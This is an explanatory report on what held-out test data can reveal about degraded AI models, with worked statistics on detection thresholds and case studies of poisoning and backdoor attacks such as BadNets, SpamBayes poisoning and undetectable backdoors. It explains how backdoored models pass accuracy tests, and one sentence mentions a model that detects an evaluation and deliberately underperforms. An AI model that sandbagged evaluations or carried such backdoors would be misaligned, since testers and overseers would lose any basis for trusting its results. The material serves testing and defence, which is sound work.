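# What held-out test data can and cannot reveal about degraded AI systems

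## What are held-out data, developmental testing and operational testing?

A held-out test set consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the finished model performs. This is the usual way to measure such models. People who buy, certify or run AI systems also use held-out tests to notice when something has gone wrong because an attacker has tampered with a model or the conditions it works in have changed. The tests only partly serve this purpose, since they give information only about the examples in them and inputs that resemble those examples.

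Much of the vocabulary comes from the US military, which has its own offices, laws and manuals for testing equipment. Civilian organizations, such as hospitals with cancer-screening models, factories that inspect parts by camera and companies that build on language models, also have to decide what a good test score lets them expect. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined how the Air Force tests AI. Its report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), concluded that the shortcomings the committee found there reflect difficulties across the whole federal government.

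### How developers train and measure a model

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how machine learning developers instead let a model learn a procedure from many examples, correcting it when an output is wrong.

To train a model to find trucks in aerial photographs, for example, developers collect photographs and label each one "truck" or "no truck". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; an image model may have hundreds of millions. A learning algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels, scores them using an objective function, and changes the parameters to improve the score. It repeats this until the score stops improving. Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning.

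With so many parameters, a model can do well on its training photographs by fitting their peculiarities, which is called overfitting. Its training score does not show whether it has learned to recognise trucks or only those particular photographs. To find out, developers need photographs that were not used in training.

According to the guidebook, developers typically hold out 10 to 30 percent of the data. With 10,000 photographs, they might hold out 2,000 and work with 8,000. They divide the 8,000 again because training involves choices, such as the size of the model, that also need checking against unseen examples. In k-fold cross-validation, a common scheme, developers split the working data into k parts, train on all but one, check the result on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With k = 5, each round uses 6,400 photographs for training and 1,600 for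 checking. Once the results stop improving, developers usually train a final time on all 8,000, and only then test the model on the 2,000.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. It misleads where one answer is rare. A model that always predicts "terrorists are not about to attack" would be 99.99999 percent accurate, the Department of Defense points out in the guidebook, and useless. Testers therefore also compute two other quantities:

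precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 100 photographs in a test set show a truck. The model flags 80 photographs as showing one and is right about 60 of them. Its precision is 60/80, or 75 percent, and its recall is 60/100, or 60 percent.

### Four kinds of data

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It distinguishes four kinds of data.

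| Kind of data | Purpose | Where the examples come from | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it; nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers |
| Validation | Developers check how learning is going and tune the settings that control it | The same population as the training data | Developers |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the trained model's capabilities and limitations | Possibly the same population as the training and validation data | Developers and testers |
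| Independent test | Testers assess operational performance and robustness to changing conditions | No example in common with the other sets; includes kinds of example that are new to the model | Testers only |

The test dataset is the usual held-out test set, and under the manual it "may be drawn from the same population" as the data the model learned from. When developers split one collection into training and test data, the test photographs are new to the model but the same in kind. Testing on them exposes memorisation, but not a gap or quirk that runs through the whole collection. For example, if trucks in the collection nearly always stand on tarmac, a model that has only learned to detect tarmac will score well on both the training and test data.

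The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force report, notes that a model trained without data from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them. A test set split off from the same data has no freezing days either, so the model's score on it will not reflect this weakness.

The Department of Defense asks that training, validation and test data all be operationally representative. Fully achieving this would narrow the gap, but developers probably can't. Another National Academies chapter, *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), distinguishes two properties of a dataset. Data are sound if each sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete if the samples cover all potential inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve because real conditions keep changing, rare events are hard to record, and data on situations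 that have not yet occurred can only come from simulation.

The Pentagon addresses this problem with an independent test dataset that developers never see, so they cannot tune a model to it, knowingly or otherwise. The dataset must also include examples from outside the range of the training data and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. A dataset can have one of these safeguards without the other. The 2025 guidebook lets testers create an independent set by subdividing the data that developers set aside from their own collection, and it advises checking that the resulting parts are statistically similar. Testers hold such a set separately, but it comes from the same source as the developers' other data.

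The manual does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by making sequences of choices in pursuit of a goal. The department left both out until test procedures for them mature. Such models can still be tested on data their developers never see. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST started a civilian programme that does this, described in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). Organisations submit unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data as a neutral third party. The first three tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* test how well large vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme opened with results from only one model.

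### Developmental and operational testing

A test set measures a model, which is one part of a system that also includes sensors, other software, displays and people. The military tests that whole system in two ways, through developmental testing and operational testing.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system and checks whether it meets its technical requirements. It covers components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, and engineers use the results to revise the design. Measuring a model on held-out data is a form of developmental testing. In operational testing, typical users try the whole system under realistic conditions and threats, to find out whether they can do their job with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing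 as an assessment of mission capability, in conditions as close as possible to those of combat. Title 10 of the U.S. Code likewise defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users.

Different people run developmental and operational testing. Contractors and government test teams do developmental testing to support the programme that is developing the system. Each military department has a separate agency for operational testing, and a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them all. The U.S. Code makes the Director independent of the officials who buy weapons, and does not allow the Director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. In major programmes, it also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test, unless the plan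 is for them to support the system in combat as well.

The Director's office has recently shrunk. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025. It had 30 in June, after the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts, and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the cuts streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle.

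Developmental and operational testing both end by comparing the system's measured performance with a requirement, the lowest performance the customer will accept. The programme office writes these thresholds into a master plan. The right thresholds depend on the job. The National Academies note that a targeting system may need high precision at the expense of recall, while high recall may suit surveillance better. A model that falls short goes back for more training until it meets the thresholds. In the traditional sequence for aircraft, a system that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. A system that passes both is cleared for use.

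AI fits this sequence poorly. According to the National Academies, one of the main differences between AI and older equipment is that AI has no clear line between developmental and operational testing. Developers keep retraining a model after it enters service, and each retrained version must be evaluated again.

### Attack and environment

Degradation is a loss of performance from any cause. An adversary can cause it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a stop sign so that an image classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. The environment can also cause it. As dirt builds up on a camera, for example, its pictures gradually become less like the ones the model was trained on, and errors become more frequent. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

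Three kinds of attack recur in the literature. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. It appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An adversarial example is an input, like the stop sign, that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong.

A National Academies committee found no standard definition of "AI corruption", so it wrote its own. It defines the term as deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that makes the system produce missing, inaccurate or misleading results, denies or degrades its use, or forces it to expose hidden information from its training or configuration. Examples include fog that distorts a sensor's input and a break-in at the server that runs the model. The term is broader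 than degradation, since a model that leaks its training data to an attacker may lose no accuracy, in which case a held-out test of accuracy would not detect the leak.

Adversaries and dirt are still worth distinguishing as causes, because only an adversary can adapt to a test. The committee warns that an adversary with read-only access to the training and test datasets can use them to work out how to make a deployed system fail, even if it worked properly in both developmental and operational testing.

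### The National Academies' claim

In its chapter on technical risks, the National Academies committee writes that developmental testing on held-out data can serve "as a defense against some attacks" if the attack pushes the model's performance below the required range. Operational testing can reveal degradation caused by the environment, which may be a reason to retrain the model on new data. Neither kind of testing can be relied on to find backdoors, because they take effect only when the adversary triggers them, and the committee considers it "intractable to test against all possible triggers".

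For backdoors, it recommends making the attack hard to carry out and, if the attacker aims to lower overall performance, monitoring the model while it runs. Testers would then simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail, and check that the monitor detects it.

This is an expert committee's judgement, and the passage contains no experiment or figure to support it. The committee writes "some" without specifying which attacks lower a held-out score and which leave it unchanged, or how large a loss has to be before testers can tell it from chance. The committee pairs held-out tests with attacks and operational tests with the environment, but each kind of test could also detect the other problem. A held-out set that included winter photographs could expose a weakness in cold weather, and an operational test with a realistic opponent could expose an attack. The research literature does not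 settle the matter directly either, since the committee found that work on adversarial attacks concentrates on benchmark datasets, which it judged inadequate for simulating attacks in operation.

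## What must be true for a held-out test to reveal a degradation?

Given a test set and a requirement, testers can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out how large a loss must be before they can tell it from chance.

In an invented example, testers run the truck-detection model on 2,000 held-out aerial photographs, and the customer requires 90 percent accuracy. The undamaged model labels 1,880 photographs correctly, or 94 percent, so it passes by four percentage points.

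### What a test score estimates

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody sees in full. The score on the test estimates the model's average score over that population. The truck model's 94 percent therefore estimates its expected accuracy on all the photographs that the same collection method could have produced, but not on photographs collected in another way.

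A different draw of 2,000 photographs would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For accuracy p on n photographs, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.94 and n = 2,000, the standard error is about half a percentage point. In roughly 95 percent of draws, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, which here means between 93 and 95 percent. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent draws from one population. The interval also assumes enough photographs for the average to follow a bell curve.

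Hoeffding's inequality does without the bell curve. It holds for any number n of independent examples whose scores lie between 0 and 1:

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for ε with n = 2,000 gives three points, so the interval widens to 91–97 percent. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses the same inequality to calculate how large a test set must be. Testers need 185 examples to be within ten points of the truth with 95 percent confidence, and 26,492 to be within one point with 99 percent confidence.

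The bound is loose because it also has to cover models that are right half the time, whose scores vary most. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that it is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Langford, in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), urged researchers to report a tighter bound computed directly from the binomial distribution. For the truck model, this bound is about 7 percent, the highest true error rate at which 120 or fewer errors in 2,000 would still happen 5 percent of the time.

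All of these calculations require a fixed model that nobody has tuned on the test photographs, and the guarantee can weaken quickly when developers keep reusing the same test set. They also require the test items to be independent, a condition that is easy to violate. DROP, a reading test for language models, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. Aerial photographs from one flight are similarly related because they share weather, camera and terrain. If the 2,000 photographs came from 100 flights, and the model was always right or always wrong on a whole flight, the test would be equivalent to only 100 independent trials. Its standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 0.5, and the 95 percent interval would extend below the requirement.

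### How a loss reaches the overall score

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Sort the photographs into kinds, such as clear and foggy, and let kind k make up a share w_k of the test set. If the model's accuracy on that kind is a_k, then

overall accuracy = Σ w_k × a_k

As long as testers keep the same test set, the shares stay fixed, and so

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_k × (change in a_k)

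Suppose the model loses six points on every kind of photograph. The shares add up to 1, so overall accuracy also falls by six points, to 88 percent. The test detects this drop, because a model that is truly 88 percent accurate would reach 90 percent by luck only about three times in a thousand.

Now suppose the model's accuracy falls by 40 points in fog and stays the same everywhere else. Fog appears in 2 percent of the test photographs, or 40 of them, so overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, and the model passes with 93.2 percent. If it was equally accurate in fog and clear weather before, it is now right about 54 percent of the time in fog. A customer who uses it where half the photographs are foggy would then get 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 54 = 74 percent accuracy.

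Finally, suppose an attacker plants a backdoor whose trigger is a yellow square on a truck's roof, and no test photograph contains such a square. The affected share of the test set is zero, so the score doesn't change, however badly the model fails on photographs that contain the trigger.

| Degradation | Share of test photographs × loss | Test accuracy | Accuracy where half the photographs are foggy |
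|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94% | 94% |
| Six points everywhere | 1.00 × 6 | 88% | 88% |
| 40 points in fog | 0.02 × 40 | 93.2% | 74% |
| Backdoor, trigger in no test photograph | 0 × any loss | 94% | 94% until someone shows it the trigger |

### Four conditions for detection

For a held-out test to reveal a degradation reliably, the test set must include the affected inputs, and their share of the set multiplied by the loss on them must exceed both the safety margin and the sampling noise. The labels and data must also be sound, and testers must measure the same system that people use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists similar conditions for safety tests of language models: enough trials, test inputs that represent those in use, and good results that carry over to inputs outside the test.

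Planning can get some of the affected inputs into the test set. Testers can anticipate fog and photograph it, but they would have to guess the yellow square. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose writing down the mix of conditions first and collecting test data to match, instead of splitting whatever data developers already have. Their example for a self-driving car is 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights.

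A model that scores above the pass mark can fail badly on one kind of input and still pass. The truck model has four points to spare, so it can get every photograph of one kind wrong and still pass if that kind makes up less than about 4.3 percent of the test set. It could get every foggy photograph wrong and still score 92.1 percent. A 40-point loss in fog would use up the margin only if at least a tenth of the photographs were foggy. Better models have wider margins, so a pass-or-fail test can miss larger local failures in them.

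Sampling noise then makes results near the threshold uncertain. A model whose true accuracy is 89.5 percent should fail, but it passes about one time in four. The truck model's accuracy has to drop by a little over five points before it fails the test 95 times out of 100.

Testers who have an earlier score can look for a drop as well as check the requirement. If the two scores come from separate sets of 2,000 photographs, a fall from 94 to 93.2 percent is about as large as the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. Miller recommends using the same set both times and comparing the answers photograph by photograph. If the only change is that 16 foggy photographs went from right to wrong, the standard error of the difference shrinks to 0.2 percentage points, and the 0.8-point drop is four times that size.

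This comparison works well for checking whether someone has tampered with a finished model, but less well after retraining, which changes answers in both directions. If 76 answers went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 16, but the standard error would be about 0.6 points and the drop could again be due to chance. If an attacker poisoned the model from the start, there may be no clean version to compare it with. Sampling a language model's answers also adds noise and, according to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

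Accurate labels matter because the score only measures agreement with them. If the person who labelled the foggy photographs missed the same trucks as the model, the model's misses count as correct answers. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes finding the right answer to compare with as one of the overarching difficulties in testing machine learning.

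They also found a lot of research on testing a model alone, but little on testing it with the rest of the software or after deployment. A truck model may pass a test on full-size photographs and then receive compressed ones from the aircraft's radio link, so the test score doesn't describe the system in use. Some models could also cause such a mismatch themselves. Kaur notes that a model that detects an evaluation can deliberately underperform on it.

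### Reporting the foggy photographs separately

The simplest remedy for the fog problem is to report accuracy on the 40 foggy photographs separately. A model that is right 54 percent of the time in fog will get about 22 of them right, or 55 percent, which is clearly below a 90 percent requirement.

Forty photographs is a small sample, though. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and found that the usual error bars were too narrow. Even with 100 examples, the usual "95 percent" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets every example right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a test of 40 leaves plenty of uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions.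 They also advise treating each subset separately, because a large test set doesn't make the estimate for a small subset more precise.

For 22 right out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 40 to 69 percent. That rules out 90 percent, but the model could fail in fog anywhere from three to six times in ten. A milder problem would be harder to establish. With 34 right out of 40, or 85 percent, the interval runs from 71 to 93 percent, so the model might or might not meet the requirement. To measure accuracy in fog to within about five points, testers would need about 380 foggy photographs. If 2 percent of photographs are foggy, they would have to collect about 19,000 at random, so it makes more sense to collect foggy photographs deliberately.

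*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures in the test data by type. The model found 98.1 percent of all the fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. Because there were so few subtle fractures, the worse result on them lowered the overall figure by only about half a point. The gap was statistically significant, although the Wilson interval for subtle fractures was wide, from about 76 to 96 percent.

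Splitting the results requires someone to know which split matters. In the hip data, a radiologist supplied the categories. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also searched a model's errors for patterns and had an algorithm group similar images. In one set of chest X-rays, the algorithm separated images with and without a medical device that turned out to matter, but it found no useful separation in a set of bone and joint X-rays. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises marking the relevant subsets of a test dataset, and notes that results on subsets are an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator.

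Splitting the test data too finely makes false alarms more likely. If testers check 20 kinds of photograph and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent when the checks are independent. Testers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each check, but then they need more photographs of each kind. Choosing the few important kinds before seeing the results helps.

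### What a test with no failures allows

Some failures are serious enough that testers hope to see none at all. Suppose that in the 2,000 photographs the truck model never once mistakes a school bus for a truck. If it makes this mistake on a fraction p of photographs, the chance of seeing none in n photographs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and so

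p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With n = 2,000, it allows a rate of up to 0.15 percent. Over a million photographs in use, that would be up to 1,500 school buses. (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same clean result, would allow 2.7 percent, which shows how loose it is for rare events.)

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases. The rule gives a pessimistic limit. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that decision makers also want a best guess, and suggest 2/(5n), which is 0.02 percent for 2,000 photographs. The pessimistic limit is the right figure for deciding whether a test has excluded a danger.

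Kaur asks how well a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, distinguishes a dangerous failure rate from an acceptable one. If the dangerous rate is 1 percent, requiring 299 clean trials keeps the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5 percent, roughly as the rule of three predicts. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer failures. On a test of 520 harmful requests, a model that fails once in 1,000 times is 77 percent as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails once in 2,000 times. For any failure rate below about 1.4 per 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than one half as high.

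The rule of three also depends on the test photographs coming from the same population as those in use, and a backdoor breaks this assumption. If none of 2,000 test photographs shows a yellow square, testers can be fairly confident that such squares appear in less than 0.15 percent of photographs from that population. That limit may not hold in use, because the attacker can paint a yellow square on every truck.

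### Errors with unequal costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that this hides the failures that matter most, and that a system with 99 percent accuracy may have severe faults within the remaining 1 percent. If a self-driving car misclassifies a pedestrian, the error lowers its accuracy no more than misclassifying a can on the street. Accuracy also ignores the circumstances of an error, such as whether someone is crossing the road when the car misses a stop sign.

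A model can therefore get much worse without any change in its accuracy, even when the test set contains every affected input. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 photographs show a truck. The original model misses 20 trucks and raises 100 false alarms, which makes 120 errors. After an attack, it misses 100 trucks and raises 20 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 94 percent, but its recall has fallen from 96 to 80 percent. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed truck does 50, the total harm has risen from 1,100 to 5,020 units. A test that also set a high enough minimum for recall would have revealed the degradation.

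Weighting the errors by cost also changes the result for fog:

average cost = Σ w_k × (error rate on kind k) × (cost of an error on kind k)

Suppose an error in clear weather does 1 unit of harm and an error in fog does 10, perhaps because the crew can't check by looking out of the window. The 40-point loss in fog then more than doubles the average harm per photograph, from 0.07 to 0.15 units, but lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points.

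Errors on rare inputs often do serious harm, and in medicine serious disease is usually less common than mild disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. But 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The model scored 0.94 on those and 0.77 on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk.

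Someone has to choose the weights for different errors, and a weight of 10 or 50 can look arbitrary. Plain accuracy also involves a choice, because it sets every weight to 1, which is hard to defend in the case of trucks and even harder in the case of lungs. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest setting a separate requirement for each condition instead of weighting errors. In their example, a car on a fine day must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians but only 80 percent of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians about and they take priority.

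## Which attacks on training data does a held-out test catch, and which pass it?

An attacker who tampers with training data influences which inputs the model gets wrong. A held-out test can catch errors on ordinary inputs, but it will probably miss errors that occur only on inputs the attacker has picked or marked.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail so often that its owner stops using it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, demonstrated such an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. The filter gives each word a score that rises with the share of spam messages containing it, then combines the scores of the words in a new message that most strongly indicate spam or legitimate mail.

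In one attack on a spam filter, the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam but also contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on them, the filter treated those words as signs of spam. About 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1 percent, made it misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail, while its handling of spam hardly changed. If half the messages in a test set are legitimate, accuracy falls by about 18 percentage points. The standard error on 1,000 held-out messages is at most 1.6 points, so a drop this large would not be mistaken for chance.

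The 1 percent figure understates the attack's size, because the attack messages were very long. At 2 percent of messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so anyone who checked message lengths would have noticed it.

In label flipping, a simpler attack, the attacker gives training examples the wrong labels. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that lowering a model's general performance this way may take a large share of the data. If an attacker flips 10 percent of the truck labels at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by nine to one among photographs of every kind, and a model that follows the majority learns the right answer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a classical result that puts a number on this. When a fraction η of labels is wrong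 at random, the number of examples a learner needs grows by a factor of

1/(1 − 2η)²

The factor is about 1.6 for η = 0.1 and 25 for η = 0.4. An attacker who flips labels at random therefore has to corrupt a lot of data to do much damage, and a held-out test detects damage that large.

NIST concludes that standard measures such as accuracy, precision and recall usually expose indiscriminate poisoning. By then, the developers have already paid for the training. A test before release also cannot catch later poisoning of a system that keeps learning. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from Twitter users, and withdrew it within 24 hours of its release because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which also kept learning after release.

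### Screening training examples with held-out data

Nelson and colleagues also used held-out data to find poisoned messages before the filter learned from them. Their method, Reject on Negative Impact, measures how much each new message harms the filter:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from a pool of existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
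3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, average the results, and reject the new message if it does significant harm.

The researchers tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Adding an attack message to the training data reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those two figures catches every attack message and rejects no ordinary one.

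Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, and it was small. There were no false alarms in 120 messages, but by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could still be 2.5 percent. The method works partly because the training sets are tiny. One message among 21 is almost 5 percent of the data, so its effect is easy to see. One document among billions would have no measurable effect on a large language model, and nobody could afford to retrain such a model for every document.

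Reject on Negative Impact failed completely against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, which aims to block one particular email. For example, a company might send a customer spam full of a competitor's name and products to stop the customer from receiving the competitor's bid. In tests on 20 target emails, attackers who guessed 30 percent of a target's words changed how the filter classified it 60 percent of the time. The screening method could not distinguish the attack messages from ordinary spam, because they harm an email that has not arrived yet and may not harm the messages in the validation set. A held-out test of the finished filter misses the attack for the same reason.

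### What clean accuracy should have been

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that no adversary has altered. Even when poisoning lowers it, testers may not notice unless they know how high it should have been. The truck model could lose three points to poisoning and still meet its requirement, and a customer who has never seen an unpoisoned version would have no reason to think 91 percent is low.

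Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe this situation formally. A user pays a trainer to produce a model F, does not fully trust the trainer, and keeps back a labelled dataset D that the trainer never sees. The user accepts the model only if

A(F, D) ≥ a*

where A is the model's accuracy on D and a* is the target accuracy.

Gu and colleagues suggest that a* could come from the user's knowledge of the task or requirements, a contract with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trains in-house. All of these can be well below what honest training would achieve. If the user sets a* at the 85 percent their own model reaches, and an honest trainer would have delivered 94, a dishonest trainer can deliver a model up to nine points worse that still passes. A model of the same design, trained on data from a trusted source, would be a much better basis for a*,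 but a user who could train one would have little need for the trainer. A comparison model trained on the same poisoned data doesn't help, since its accuracy may have fallen too.

### How a backdoored model passes

A backdoor attacker doesn't need this slack. The attacker in *BadNets* wants the model to reach a* on D and to give the wrong output whenever an input contains the trigger. These goals don't conflict, because D contains no triggers. A network with enough capacity can learn both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

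Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with a small bright mark in one corner and a false label. Across 90 attacks, each of which made the model mistake one digit for another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.

They then trained a model to find US traffic signs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Each trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, placed on a sign. The attack was meant to make the model classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

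| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb as trigger | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower as trigger | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on one near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

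The often-cited loss of less than 1 percent in clean accuracy in *BadNets* applies to two of its three backdoor triggers, the yellow square (0.7 points) and the flower (no loss). On a test set of 2,000 signs, 0.7 points is about one standard error, so a tester could not distinguish it from chance. The bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and a user who had set the required accuracy, a*, at 88 percent would have rejected that model. All three backdoored models also did worse on clean speed-limit signs, by between 3.6 and 12 points. Requiring 80 percent accuracy on each kind of sign would have stopped the bomb model too, but the tester would have seen only poor accuracy on speed-limit signs and no hint of a backdoor. An attacker can also measure clean accuracy, and would deliver the flower model.

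Gu and colleagues contrast their backdoor attack with an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, who poisoned 10 percent of the data in a system that many users train together. The poisoned model misclassified one whole class of input 99 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues argue that a validation set would reveal this because the affected inputs are ordinary. If that class made up a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy would drop by almost ten points. A backdoor can cause errors just as reliably, but only on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and the test set has none.

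### Poisoning aimed at single inputs

Some attackers want the model to get one particular input wrong, such as a photograph of one truck, without adding any mark to it. Even if that photograph were among 2,000 test photographs, the error would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

An attacker can carry out targeted poisoning without controlling the labels. Security companies, for example, let anyone submit suspicious files, which the companies then label. An attacker can submit files that are labeled correctly but still change how a model trained on them classifies another file. NIST calls this "clean-label" poisoning. Because the labels are correct, checking them does not reveal the attack.

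Other attacks target a whole group of similar inputs. According to NIST, the number of poisoned examples they need is proportional to the size of the group, so attacking a small group takes few. Errors on a small group also barely change the overall test score, and testers can check the group separately only if they know which one the attacker chose.

NIST considers targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends protecting the data by controlling who can change it and recording where it came from. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can change the model, also offers some protection but can reduce accuracy.

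### Trying every trigger

Testers could put triggers into the test set themselves, if they could guess them. Suppose they know that the trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each black or white, somewhere on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The patch fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. Each of its nine pixels has two possible values, which makes 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The number of possible triggers is

900 × 512 = 460,800

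Trying each one on 100 images would take about 46 million runs of the model, which is feasible for a small image classifier.

Trying every possible trigger becomes impractical as soon as the testers know a little less. If each pixel can take any of 256 shades of grey, the number of patterns rises from 2⁹ to 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. Multiplied by 900 positions, that gives about 4 × 10²⁴ triggers. At a billion runs a second, trying each of them on just one image would take about 135 million years, and that covers only a small square patch on a tiny image. NIST lists attacks whose triggers are sunglasses, reflections, or patterns spread over the whole picture. In text, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000, and a trigger can also be a style of writing.

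These counts support the National Academies committee's judgement that testing every possible trigger is intractable. But a tester who can look inside the model may be able to work out the trigger without trying every candidate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some settings, a cleverer search provably fails too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model, then checks the model's accuracy on held-out applications. The company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

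"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

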